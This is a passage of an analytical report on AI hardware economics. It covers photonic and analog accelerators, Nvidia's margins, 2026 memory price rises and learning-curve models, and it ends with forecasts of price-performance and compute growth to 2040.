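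Until 2025, photonic processors had run only simple benchmarks, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. Two papers in *Nature* that April described processors that went beyond these. Lightmatter's processor has four 128 × 128 optical matrices. Nature Asia reports that it ran the language model BERT and the image network ResNet about as accurately as electronic chips, and also generated Shakespeare-like text and played Pac-Man. Lightmatter's own *a new kind of computer* gives 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format, using 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. The four matrices hold 65,536 weights, so the figure matches one multiply-and-add per weight at a billion cycles a second. This is 1.6 trillion operations per joule if each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, as for GPUs, and 0.8 trillion if it counts as one. An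 H100 performs 1.4 trillion per joule in FP16, using the GPU count. The 78 watts are for a package of six chips, so they should cover the converters but probably not external memory, which the H100's power rating includes.

The other paper, *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025), comes from Lightelligence. Physics World describes a chip with over 16,000 photonic components that multiplies binary vectors of 64 entries, so it tests response time more than neural-network arithmetic. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* gives a delay of 150 picoseconds for one optical multiplication, after the inputs have come from on-chip memory through a digital-to-analog converter.

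*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine that removes most of the conversions between analog and digital signals. Light from 16 tiny LEDs passes through a screen that encodes the weights and reaches 16 detectors. Analog electronics apply the nonlinear step and feed the result back to the LEDs. The signal circulates until it settles, after about nine rounds of 20 nanoseconds each, and the machine reads it out digitally only at the end. The repeated rounds also correct for noise. The machine suits only models that compute by repeating the same step, which are a small family so far.

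The machine holds 256 weights at 9 bits, or 4,096 when it runs sixteen small models in turn. It classified images of handwritten digits and clothing, and its results matched those of its digital simulation for 99.8% of the images. But a digital layer with 12,544 weights processed each image first, so in the 256-weight version the optics held only about 2% of the weights. At one pass every 20 nanoseconds, the machine does about 26 billion operations a second, roughly 1/80,000 of an H100's FP8 peak. The often-quoted 500 trillion operations per joule, over 100 times a GPU's efficiency, is a projection for a larger future machine.

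| System | Largest AI task | Weights held at once | Trillion operations per joule | What the energy figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 64-core chip | Small image and sequence models | 4.2 million | 2.5–9.8 | Matrix multiplication with converters |
| Lightmatter | BERT, ResNet | 65,536 | 0.8–1.6 | Package of six chips |
| Microsoft | Handwritten digits, clothing | 256 | 500 | Projection |
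| Array cited by Chen and colleagues | None | one array | 128 | Array only |
| H100 | Large language models | Limited by HBM | 2.8 (FP8), 1.4 (FP16) | Whole chip with HBM, at peak speed |

The best result for an optical system against current GPUs comes from a simulated comparison by Zhu and colleagues. The optical system, which Zhu himself designed, loads both matrices through fast modulators, so it can handle attention. In the simulation, it used less energy per operation, including memory traffic, than Nvidia's B200. It would do about 31 trillion multiply-and-adds a second, 1/32 of an H100's FP8 peak. Nobody has measured a chip of this kind at full scale.

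### The case for inference

Inference suits analog hardware because the weights stay fixed and the models tolerate low precision. Chen and colleagues expect most of the benefit in prefill, where arithmetic limits speed. They argue that long agent sessions, larger batches and guessing several tokens at a time all make inference speed depend more on arithmetic. They also cite a study of a cloud accelerator whose computing arrays used most of the energy once data movement had been carefully optimized. If arithmetic took 60% of the energy, cutting its energy use by a factor of 25 would cut the total by a factor of 2.4.

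McMahon, who builds optical processors, is more cautious than the companies. He thinks they are unlikely to succeed first as drop-in replacements for digital accelerators, and suggests starting with uses where the input is already light, as in cameras and microscopes. For large neural networks he favours a free-space multiplier with 10,000 inputs and outputs that completes one matrix-vector multiplication per nanosecond. It would do 2 × 10^17 operations a second, equal to the FP8 peak of 40 GB300s. At 8 bits it would also take in 10 trillion bytes a second and put out the same number, while Ironwood's HBM supplies 7.3 trillion. If liquid-crystal screens held the weights, changing their pattern would take about a millisecond, long enough for a million multiplications. The machine would therefore have to pass millions of vectors through each set of weights before loading the next, or use a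 separate screen for every part of the model.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites a study of transformers on optical hardware that also found energy savings mainly at large model and batch sizes. Data centres run large models in large batches, which is the best reason not to rule out optical hardware for the late 2030s.

### The case for training

The argument for training is much weaker. Proponents want to train on the analog hardware itself so that the model learns to compensate for the particular chip's flaws. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* demonstrates this with two modulators that can change weights 60 billion times a second, fast enough for any training method. The device learned to classify images of 112 × 112 pixels. It does 120 billion operations a second, about 1/8,000 of an H100's FP16 speed.

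Updating a weight once per training step would be practical even on slower hardware, because each step uses every weight for many tokens. The backward pass is the obstacle because it computes the weight gradients by multiplying two matrices that are both new at every step, as in attention. These multiplications make up about a third of training arithmetic. McMahon also considers it hard for any analog computer to exceed about 10 bits of precision, while the 4-bit training recipes still keep their master weights in FP32 and some layers in BF16, so those parts would have to stay digital. Phase-change cells would also wear out under constant rewriting, a concern that Zhu and colleagues raise for training in particular.

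### Companies and likely share

Lightmatter, the best-funded optical computing company, had raised $850 million by October 2025 at a valuation of $4.4 billion. It has found a better market in using light to carry data, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that its recent products are overwhelmingly optical links between chips, not optical processors. Lightelligence has stayed with computing longer. It demonstrated its first prototype, Comet, on handwritten digits in 2019 and released PACE in 2021, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Lightelligence puts new chip through its paces*. Lightelligence's *PACE 2* describes a 2025 accelerator card with a 128 × 128 optical matrix and 8-bit output.

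Analog and in-memory electronics have a mixed record. Mythic, which sold analog flash chips for cameras and other small devices, ran out of money in 2022 and restarted with new funding the next year. Untether AI, whose digital chips did arithmetic beside their memory, closed in 2025. Digital designs with large on-chip memories have done better commercially. Nvidia, for example, licensed technology from Groq, which makes chips of this kind.

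The scale of existing AI hardware makes a quick change unlikely. A GB200 does about 19 times as many 16-bit operations a second as Lightmatter's prototype, even when each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Matching 1% of the roughly five million Blackwell chips that Epoch assumes would take about a million Lightmatter packages. To compete in the early 2030s, a company would need a competitive data-centre design nearly ready now, and none has published system-level measurements on a model with billions of weights. Analog, in-memory and optical hardware will probably supply well below 1% of AI compute in those years, nearly all of it for inference on small devices or in pilot systems.

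By the late 2030s, analog hardware seems likely to hold 1–3% of AI compute only if dense analog memory works at scale, and a share of zero is also quite possible. A share of about 10% would require analog chips that hold whole models, attention circuits that cope with changing matrices, and digital competitors that stop improving. Even then, training would probably stay entirely digital. If 3% of compute moved to hardware with twice the price-performance, average price-performance across all AI compute would rise by only 1.5%. A 10% share would raise it by 5%.

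## Chip prices, margins and research spending

Price-performance can also improve without new technology if chipmakers cut prices. Nvidia has room to do so because production costs are only about a quarter of its revenue. Selling its accelerators at cost would raise the price-performance of a whole system by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, but only once. In 2026 prices rose, mainly because memory was scarce. Over a decade, spending on chips may matter more than margins, because it funds research and gives manufacturers experience.

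### What the gap between vendors measures

By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's TPU v6e gave 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025 (5.88 times an H100's, against 2.33 times for the GB300). But the TPU figure is based on procurement cost, which excludes Google's design costs and any profit it makes by renting the chips out.

At production cost, the GB300 would have better price-performance than the TPU v6e. Epoch's figures imply a GB300 price of about $42,000. If 80% of that is gross margin, as Epoch estimates for Nvidia's chips, the GB300 costs about $8,400 to make. At that price it would score 11.7 instead of 2.33, twice the TPU's figure. The comparison slightly favors Nvidia, because Google's price includes a supplier's margin and its chip is a year older. Even so, the TPU's lead is entirely due to pricing. Nvidia could match the TPU by cutting the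 GB300's price to about $16,600, and would still keep a gross margin of about 50%.

If Google sold the TPU v6e to outside customers at a 60% gross margin, its price-performance lead over the GB300 would disappear. Google and its chip partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, though Epoch's data do not yet include those sales. Google does save money when it uses the chips for its own work, so it already has most of the gain that Nvidia's customers have yet to receive.

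### Nvidia's margin in late 2026

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and competition had not yet reduced it. On a slightly different accounting basis, Nvidia reported 75.0% for the previous quarter, up from 72.5% a year earlier. If production costs and product mix were unchanged, that increase means prices were 10% higher.

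Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72% in the following quarter and 72–73% in the next fiscal year. The decline doesn't mean lower prices for buyers, because it comes from rising component costs on orders Nvidia has already priced. If selling prices hold, a fall in margin from 74.8% to 71.5% implies that production costs rose about 13%. Nvidia plans new prices for the next fiscal year to recover some of the increase. When an analyst asked Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against its customers' own chips, she avoided the question.

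### How much lower margins would save

The comments under *Slowdown After 2028* contain three incompatible estimates of what buyers would gain if this margin disappeared. One commenter expected a fourfold one-time gain, spread over the years to 2045. Another thought that data centres with Nvidia GPUs would become 30–60% cheaper, depending on the GPUs' share of the cost. Nesov, the post's author, put the avoidable margin at no more than about 60% of all-in cost, and later at about 25%.

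The fourfold figure is right for the chip alone. If 75% of the price is margin, selling at cost divides the price by 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4. For a whole system, the cost-share rule gives much less. Accelerators are 39% of the all-in cost in Bernstein's breakdown, so making them four times cheaper improves price-performance by

1 / (0.61 + 0.39/4) = 1.41x

This is a saving of 29%, close to the bottom of the 30–60% range. The top of the range comes from Nesov's cost estimate for an H100 cluster, which has $33,800 per chip for servers, about $10,200 for networking and $5,000 for land, buildings, power and cooling. If 90% of the server price were margin, removing it would save 62% of the $49,000 total. That seems too high, because Nvidia's margin is below 90% and servers also contain parts that Nvidia buys from others. Bernstein's breakdown implies about $34,000 per Blackwell chip for the building,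 power and cooling, and the chip's higher power consumption can't explain such a large increase over Nesov's $5,000.

Nvidia also could not sell at cost for long, because its margin pays for its research. Operating expenses, which include research, were 8.6% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026. If its prices covered only production costs and those expenses, they would fall to about a third of today's level.

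The table shows how several outcomes would affect a system. The last column gives cost as a yearly charge, using Epoch's rates for servers and buildings. Accelerators make up about 48% of that charge. Neither column includes electricity.

| Nvidia's margin on accelerators | Chip price, today = 1 | Gain by construction cost | Gain by yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (today) | 1 | none | none |
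| 60% | 0.63 | 1.17x | 1.22x |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.24x | 1.32x |
| 26%, enough to cover operating expenses | 0.34 | 1.35x | 1.47x |
| 0% | 0.25 | 1.41x | 1.57x |

Serious competition would more plausibly lead to a margin of 50–60% than to the margin in the table's bottom row, so a gain of about 1.2x to 1.3x is a reasonable guess. Lower margins on Nvidia's networking equipment would add a little.

A lower margin raises the level of price-performance without changing how fast it grows afterwards. A 1.3x gain spread over ten years adds 1.027x a year and nothing after that. Nesov made the same point with a larger figure. At 1.4x a year, a 2,000-fold gain takes about 22.5 years, and removing a margin of 60% of all-in cost would shorten that by 2.8 years. If margins fall before 2030, the gain comes in the 2020s and growth in the 2030s looks slower by comparison.

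The commenter who expected a fourfold gain used it to support a forecast that price-performance will improve 1.4x a year through 2045. He combined a 1.25x yearly rise in FLOP/s per unit of chip area with a 1.1x yearly rise in chip area per dollar, which he attributed to lower margins and manufacturing costs falling about 5% a year. Replacing the fourfold gain with a system-level gain of 1.4x to 1.6x lowers his forecast to about 1.34x a year. Also removing the 5% fall in manufacturing costs, which is inconsistent with rising wafer prices, lowers it to about 1.27x.

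Nvidia can cut its margin only so far, after which margin cuts can no longer lower chip prices. Nesov was wary of setting margins aside as a special case, because Moore's law may also consist largely of one-time gains that people noticed at different times. That is a fair warning about technology, but there a new improvement can follow an old one.

### Scarce memory in 2026

Memory suppliers raised prices in 2026 faster than designers improved chips. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports that DRAM contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, with a rise of about 20% expected in the fourth. Together, these increases would compound to a threefold rise in nine months. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce forecast a smaller fourth-quarter rise of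 10–15% for conventional DRAM, and a rise of 15–20% for flash memory.

Prices for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) follow those of ordinary DRAM with a delay because customers buy HBM on longer contracts. The two compete for the same production lines, and by early 2026 ordinary server memory was earning suppliers more per wafer, which gave them a reason to ask more for HBM. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) reports that Samsung sought a price in the mid-to-high $4 range per gigabit for HBM4, against about $1.50 for its current HBM3E. These are asking prices, and Samsung has not confirmed them.

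TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027, partly because customers are moving to newer, more expensive generations. For HBM4 alone, IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026) reports a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, up from $2.05 in 2026.

For an accelerator with 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM4, the memory would cost the maker about $4,700 at the 2026 price and $6,900–12,700 at the 2027 prices. The extra $2,200–7,900 is 2–7% of the $108,000 per GPU that Morgan Stanley's estimate implies for a Rubin rack. If Nvidia raised its price enough to keep a 72.5% margin on the added cost, the increase would be $8,000–29,000 per GPU, or 7–27%. An increase at the high end would cancel most of a year's price-performance improvement at the long-run trend.

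Chipmakers can limit the effect of rising memory prices by buying less memory. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026) describes GPU makers considering stacks of eight DRAM dies instead of twelve. TrendForce expects the shorter stack to cost 10–20% more per gigabit, because stacks of any height need one base die. The shorter stack would still cost 20–27% less in total, and it would hold a third less data. Nvidia is reportedly considering the change for Rubin Ultra, and the same supply of DRAM dies would then equip 50% more GPUs. Buyers would get more peak FLOP/s per dollar, but the chip would run out of memory sooner.

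TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total capital spending grows 50%. This implies that their spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. But Nvidia, whose largest customers are these same companies, expects its revenue to grow 75% in a fiscal year that covers nearly the same months. The 68% estimate is therefore probably too high, though a rise in memory's share is consistent with contract prices.

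Leading-edge chip production capacity is also in short supply, and TSMC's planned price increases for 2027 add to the pressure on chip prices. Bajarin argues that AI buyers judge a chip by the revenue or output it produces, so they accept a higher price per transistor without much negotiation. As long as they do, suppliers have little reason to pass on their savings.

Some of these prices will outlast the shortage. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mostly because of multi-year memory contracts. It expects to pay $203 billion of the total in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028 and $92 billion the year after. TrendForce expects flash prices to start falling in the second quarter of 2027, but conventional DRAM prices to keep rising, by 8–31% over the year. *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026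 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Counterpoint, another research firm, expects DRAM prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

New factories eventually end memory shortages, as they have before. The main risk in a forecast of the 2030s is the choice of starting year. If memory returns to its old price, a trend that starts from 2026 prices will look faster in later years. A trend that ends in 2027 will understate how fast the underlying technology is improving.

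### Wright's law when output stops growing

Lower margins and memory shortages move prices up or down for a while. Manufacturing experience could affect the growth rate itself, if costs follow Wright's law:

cost = a × Q^(−w)

Q is the total produced so far, a is a constant, and w sets how fast cost falls as Q grows. If w is 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts cost by 20%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on the cost and production histories of 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the early years and checked its forecasts against the later ones. Wright's law did best, but a simple exponential trend over time did almost as well. They found that this was because production of most technologies grows exponentially. Cumulative output then doubles at regular intervals, so both laws predict the same steady fall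 in cost. The data can distinguish the two laws only if output stops growing exponentially, which a spending plateau would cause.

Let s and p be the annual growth rates of spending and price-performance, both in natural logarithms.

1. Output, measured in computing capacity sold, grows at s + p, because each year brings more dollars and more capacity per dollar.
2. Cumulative output grows at the same rate, so Wright's law requires w = p / (s + p).
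3. When spending levels off, yearly output rises only as fast as price-performance improves.
4. Solving for price-performance t years into the plateau gives

gain = (1 + s × t)^(p/s)

In Epoch's data, quarterly spending on AI chips grew about 2.7x a year from 2023 to 2025, so s is about 1.0. Price-performance grew 1.49x a year, so p is 0.40. At those rates, the price fell about 18% with each doubling of cumulative output.

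| Years after spending levels off | Total gain, time trend | Total gain, Wright's law | Gain in that year, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49x | 1.32x | 1.32x |
| 5 | 7.3x | 2.0x | 1.08x |
| 10 | 54x | 2.6x | 1.04x |

The slowdown is sharp because output had been growing so fast. When output quadruples every year, most of the industry's cumulative experience comes from the latest year, and a year of flat output increases it by a much smaller percentage.

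Whether AI chips follow this learning curve depends on whose output is counted. The TSMC factories that make Nvidia's chips also gain experience from making phone and computer chips. If the relevant experience came from a broader industry whose sales had grown 10% a year before levelling off, and price-performance had still improved 1.49x a year, the same formula would give a 16-fold gain over ten years, or 1.32x a year. Some of the past gain did not come from experience. A shorter number format, for example, speeds up the first chip made as much as the millionth. Causation can also run the other way, because cheaper chips sell in larger numbers. The 2.6x figure is best read as a low case.

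### Research that gets harder

Wright's law treats progress as a by-product of manufacturing, whereas *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines research directly. It measures research effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. By that measure, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years only because the industry kept hiring, while the output of each researcher fell by about 7% a year.

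A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that if steady hardware gains need exponentially growing research, and chip sales pay for that research, then a plateau in chip spending would stop research from growing and reduce the gains to near zero.

The model in Bloom and colleagues' paper supports the direction of this argument but not its size. Growth equals research effort times research productivity, and productivity declines as progress accumulates. If effort had been growing at a rate n and then stayed constant, progress t years later would continue at this fraction of its old rate:

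1 / (1 + n × t)

With n at 0.07, the long-run figure, progress after ten years of flat research spending would run at 60% of its old logarithmic rate, so price-performance would improve 1.22x a year instead of 1.4x. The slowdown would be much worse if recent progress depended on the boom in research. Nvidia's operating expenses rose 54% in the year to July 2026, which makes n about 0.43, and ten years of flat spending would then reduce 1.4x a year to 1.07x. That case is probably too pessimistic, because price-performance was already improving at close to 1.4x a year before the boom.

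Nesov replied that semiconductor research takes many years to reach products, so work funded in 2022–2030 may only show up in the chips of the 2030s. He added that if extra spending has not visibly sped up progress so far, there is little reason to expect a lack of it to suddenly matter. This second point is weaker, because the same delay would hide the effects of both extra spending and a lack of it.

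Other chips also pay for process research. Another commenter on Nesov's post estimated that AI made up 5–10% of TSMC's leading-edge output in 2025, which would leave phones and computers funding most of the next node. AI's share is probably higher now, as Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026. Phone chips help fund research on transistors, but they fund little of the work on HBM, large packages or accelerator design.

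Nvidia's accounts give a stronger reason to doubt that flat sales would mean flat research spending. Research and other operating expenses take 8.6% of its revenue, and operating profit takes 66%. With no growth in sales, Nvidia could raise those expenses 7% a year for ten years and they would still take only about 17% of revenue. But price cuts would reduce the profit available for research. If competition halved prices at constant volume, Nvidia could expand those expenses about threefold before using up its operating profit, down from almost ninefold at current prices. Later research spending is therefore less certain in a forecast that includes the full gain from lower margins.

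### AI as the researcher

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider what would happen if AI systems took over the research. They separate three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, chip technology, or chip production. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems do the kind of work that engineers at Nvidia, TSMC and their equipment suppliers do now. Better chips then run more AI researchers for the same money, which design still better chips.

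Estimates by Bloom and colleagues suggest that the feedback loop from AI doing chip research could be strong. Historically, each doubling of transistor density took about 1.14 times as much research effort as the one before. If AI did all the research on a fixed budget, each doubling of price-performance would double the research effort that budget buys. Effort would then grow much faster than needed to maintain the pace of progress, so progress would speed up even if spending stayed flat.

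That conclusion depends on nearly complete automation, and thinking is only part of chip research. Engineers also have to run test wafers through a factory, wait for the results and build new equipment, and cheaper designs don't speed up any of this. The steps that still take people and machines would limit a partly automated process. New chips also take months or years to manufacture before they can run more AI researchers, whereas a software improvement can be used immediately. The limits on wire energy, voltage and number formats would apply to AI designers too, although AI might reach those limits sooner. The chip-technology loop is a reason to extend the upper end of a forecast range for the 2030s, but offers little basis for raising the middle.

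## How much compute growth hardware gains alone would sustain

The compute used in the largest AI training runs grows about 5x a year, and better price-performance supplies about a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale. On the middle estimate below, hardware gains alone would multiply the compute a fixed budget buys by about 1.25 a year until 2032 and 1.15 a year from 2033 to 2040. If spending stopped rising, growth in frontier compute would take several years to slow to those rates, because old chips would keep running beside new ones and companies could lengthen their runs or give training a larger share of their chips.

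### Growth today

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Training costs rise 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x, which multiply to 5.2x, close to the total. Part of the cost growth comes from longer training runs, whose effect Epoch AI puts at 1.4x a year. Dividing 5x by 1.49 and 1.4 leaves about 2.4x a year from companies buying or renting more expensive clusters.

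| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| More expensive clusters | 2.4x | 54% |
| Better price-performance | 1.49x | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4x | 21% |
| Total | 5x | |

An earlier Epoch AI breakdown of large models since 2018 divides the growth differently. Training compute grew 4.2x a year, while the number of chips grew 1.69x, training time 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. These three multiply to only about 3.6x because some models lack data on one or more of them. Part of the 1.41x also comes from higher spending, because faster chips usually cost more.

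The 5x trend is less certain for the past two years, because Epoch has little data on closed models released after early 2025. Figures for whole companies are more recent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or growth of about 4x a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed compute spending as growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023.

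Longer training runs will probably be the first of the three sources of growth to stop contributing. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI expected training compute to grow 2.5x to 3x a year without longer runs, and still expected a run of 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run it had an estimate for, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^29 from there in five years takes growth of 2.9x a year.

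### Published forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated when AI would match human abilities, includes an early forecast of compute growth after spending growth slows. In her model, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 1.32x as much compute each year. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output, then grows with that economy at 3% a year. For the United States, spending would reach 1% of output in the early 2040s, and compute would then grow 1.36x a year.

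Cotra expected transistor scaling, specialized chips and greater economic efficiency to lower the price of computation about a millionfold from its 2020 level. Epoch AI describes the price as leveling off after that. At 1.32x a year, a millionfold gain takes 50 years, so the price would not level off in the 2030s. The forecast has held up fairly well so far. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged Cotra close on spending and price-performance, though she left out longer training runs and assumed that algorithms would improve 1.3x a year when the actual figure was about 3x. These results come from boom years, and her assumptions about the plateau remain untested.

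Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 A100 chips and a peak of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in BF16, with the Abilene site, which should reach about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase, or 3.55x a year. Keeping up that pace until 2028 would require a $140 billion system with 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, enough to train a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Nesov considers that borderline plausible. Continuing to 2030 would cost $770 billion, which he thinks nobody will spend unless AI becomes far more useful first.

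If spending on the largest system stayed at $140 billion after 2028, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, an estimated 1.4x a year. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth from 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

Nesov took the 1.4x annual gain from Epoch's long-run trend and checked it against his own cost estimates. Replacing his $55,000 for a Blackwell chip with Bernstein's $82,000 would lower the gain those estimates imply to 1.17x. His $45,000 for an H100 may also be too low, so this does not refute the trend. But his check supports 1.4x less than it appears to.

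Commenters on the post reached similar rates by other routes. One replaced dollars with silicon:

training compute = FLOP/s per mm² × mm² of chips produced × share of those chips used in the run × training time

For the next few years, this commenter expected the first three factors to grow 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year, or about 3.4x together. Later, once the share could no longer rise, production would grow 1.3x a year and hardware 1.2x, so compute would grow 1.56x. Spending would still rise under this forecast, because buyers would have to pay for 1.3x as much silicon each year.

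Nesov reached almost the same figure by assuming that spending would rise slowly. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI companies followed the same path, one of them could spend about $420 billion a year by 2050 and spend two years' budget on a single $840 billion system. Spending would then grow about 1.1x a year and compute 1.55x, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. He expected a crash in the early 2030s, followed by a faster recovery from a lower base. Another commenter's forecast of 1.4x falls to between 1.27x and 1.34x with more realistic assumptions about margins and manufacturing costs.

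Epoch AI argues that growth in spending will slow before it stops, because larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory, which Epoch thinks a $300 billion project would need, takes four to five. On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. These delays accumulate because investors want to see returns from one round before they pay for the next. If compute kept growing at 2.2x a year, as OpenAI's stock was when Epoch made the estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Longer lead times would push that to about 2035.

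On those dates, a stock worth $15 billion in 2025 grows 1.5x a year in dollars. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, compute would grow about 2.1x a year for a decade, between today's pace and that of a full plateau. The slowdown has not yet appeared in spending, which was growing 3x a year at OpenAI in late 2026. Epoch acknowledges that each tenfold step might add only four months. Its 2026 estimate that gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build matches its earlier figures, so the argument still looks sound for projects that need new factories.

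### A combined estimate

Most of these forecasts treat the hardware gain as a single rate. The commenter who reached 1.4x split it into computation per unit of chip area and chip area per dollar, but that covers only the chips. The table below uses the results of earlier sections to cover the whole system. It measures delivered computation per dollar of all-in cost, after inflation, in whatever number format a developer trains in. The calculations are this report's own, and choosing the low, middle and high values involved judgement.

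Density and energy need weights because each affects only part of the cost. About a third of the all-in cost is power and cooling equipment, which grows with the energy the chips use. The other two-thirds grows roughly with the number of chips. For small yearly changes,

price-performance gain = (gain in work per chip)^0.67 × (gain in work per joule)^0.33

If a denser process lets each chip do 1.07x the work and cuts energy per operation by a factor of 1.06, the first term is 1.05 and the second 1.02, so the system gains 1.07x. Extra transistors add little to the cost because logic dies are about 1% of it. Better chip design improves both terms, so the system gets the full gain.

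| Driver | 2027–2032: low / middle / high | 2033–2040: low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurring gains, per year** | | |
| Transistor density | 1.02 / 1.05 / 1.07 | 1.02 / 1.05 / 1.07 |
| Energy per operation, from the process | 1.01 / 1.02 / 1.04 | 1.01 / 1.02 / 1.04 |
| Chip design | 1.03 / 1.06 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 / 1.07 |
| **One-time gains, total for the period** | | |
| Shorter number formats | 1.2 / 1.4 / 1.7 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.4 |
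| Lower chip margins | 1.0 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 1.0 / 1.1 / 1.0 |
| Memory and stacking | 1.0 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 1.05 / 1.15 / 1.3 |
| Optical links | 1.0 / 1.05 / 1.15 | 1.05 / 1.1 / 1.2 |
| **Combined gain per year** | **1.09 / 1.25 / 1.49** | **1.05 / 1.15 / 1.31** |

In the middle case, recurring gains improve price-performance by 1.135x a year until 2032. One-time gains contribute a combined 1.78x over six years, or 1.10x a year, which brings the total to 1.25x a year. After 2032 the recurring gains fall to 1.10x a year and the one-time gains to 1.04x. The main reason for the drop is that developers will have already moved to 4-bit training, and the middle case includes no gains from 2-bit training.

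Chip design is listed as a recurring gain, but it is also limited. The middle values add up to a 1.8x gain by 2040 and the high values to 3x, while a chip that spent energy only on arithmetic would gain at most 2.5x to 4x. The gains in the chip design row would therefore have to shrink again after 2040.

The low case assumes that on-chip memory barely shrinks and that Nvidia keeps its margins. In the high case, stacked transistors arrive on schedule, competition cuts margins to about 50%, and 2-bit training delivers part of its theoretical gain. The high case probably counts some gains twice, because stacking, optical links and better chip design all reduce the time chips spend waiting for data. Over the full fourteen years, the same budget would buy 2.6 times as much computation in the low case, 12 times in the middle case and about 100 times in the high case.

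An estimate built from known drivers leaves out any that nobody has thought of yet. A forecaster in 2012 would have struggled to list matrix instructions and 4-bit training as sources of the next decade's gains. Epoch's 2022 price data gave a trend of 1.33x a year, with an error range of 1.12x to 1.57x for a ten-year forecast. The middle case for 2033–2040 is near the bottom of that range. Weighting the trend and the table equally gives 1.29x a year until 2032 and 1.24x after. The later figure is the more useful correction, because makers have already designed most of the chips that will sell before 2030.

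A spending plateau would also lower the estimate. If research spending on chips stopped growing too, the annual gain would fall from 1.15x to about 1.09x after ten years under Bloom and colleagues' model.

Small differences in the yearly rate matter a great deal over a decade.

| Gain per year | Total after 10 years | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 2.6x | 80 |
| 1.15x | 4x | 54 |
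| 1.2x | 6x | 42 |
| 1.25x | 9x | 34 |
| 1.4x | 29x | 23 |
| 1.5x | 58x | 19 |

With the table's middle rates, a second 2,000-fold increase from hardware alone would take more than twice as long as Nesov's 22 years.

### Flat spending and a growing stock

If yearly spending levelled off, installed compute would still grow faster than price-performance for a while, because companies would be spending as much on hardware each year as at the peak of the boom and would have little old hardware to retire.

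Suppose spending has doubled every year, price-performance grows 1.4x a year and chips last five years. Purchases of compute have therefore grown 2.8x a year. If purchases in the last year of spending growth were 1 unit of compute, those in the four years before it were 0.357, 0.128, 0.046 and 0.016 units, and the total stock is 1.55 units. If spending then stays flat, the next year's purchases are 1.4 units and the oldest chips, which supply 0.016 units, retire. The stock rises to 2.93 units, 1.89 times its previous size.

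| Year after spending stops rising | Stock growth if price-performance grows 1.4x | Stock growth if it grows 1.25x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89x | 1.74x |
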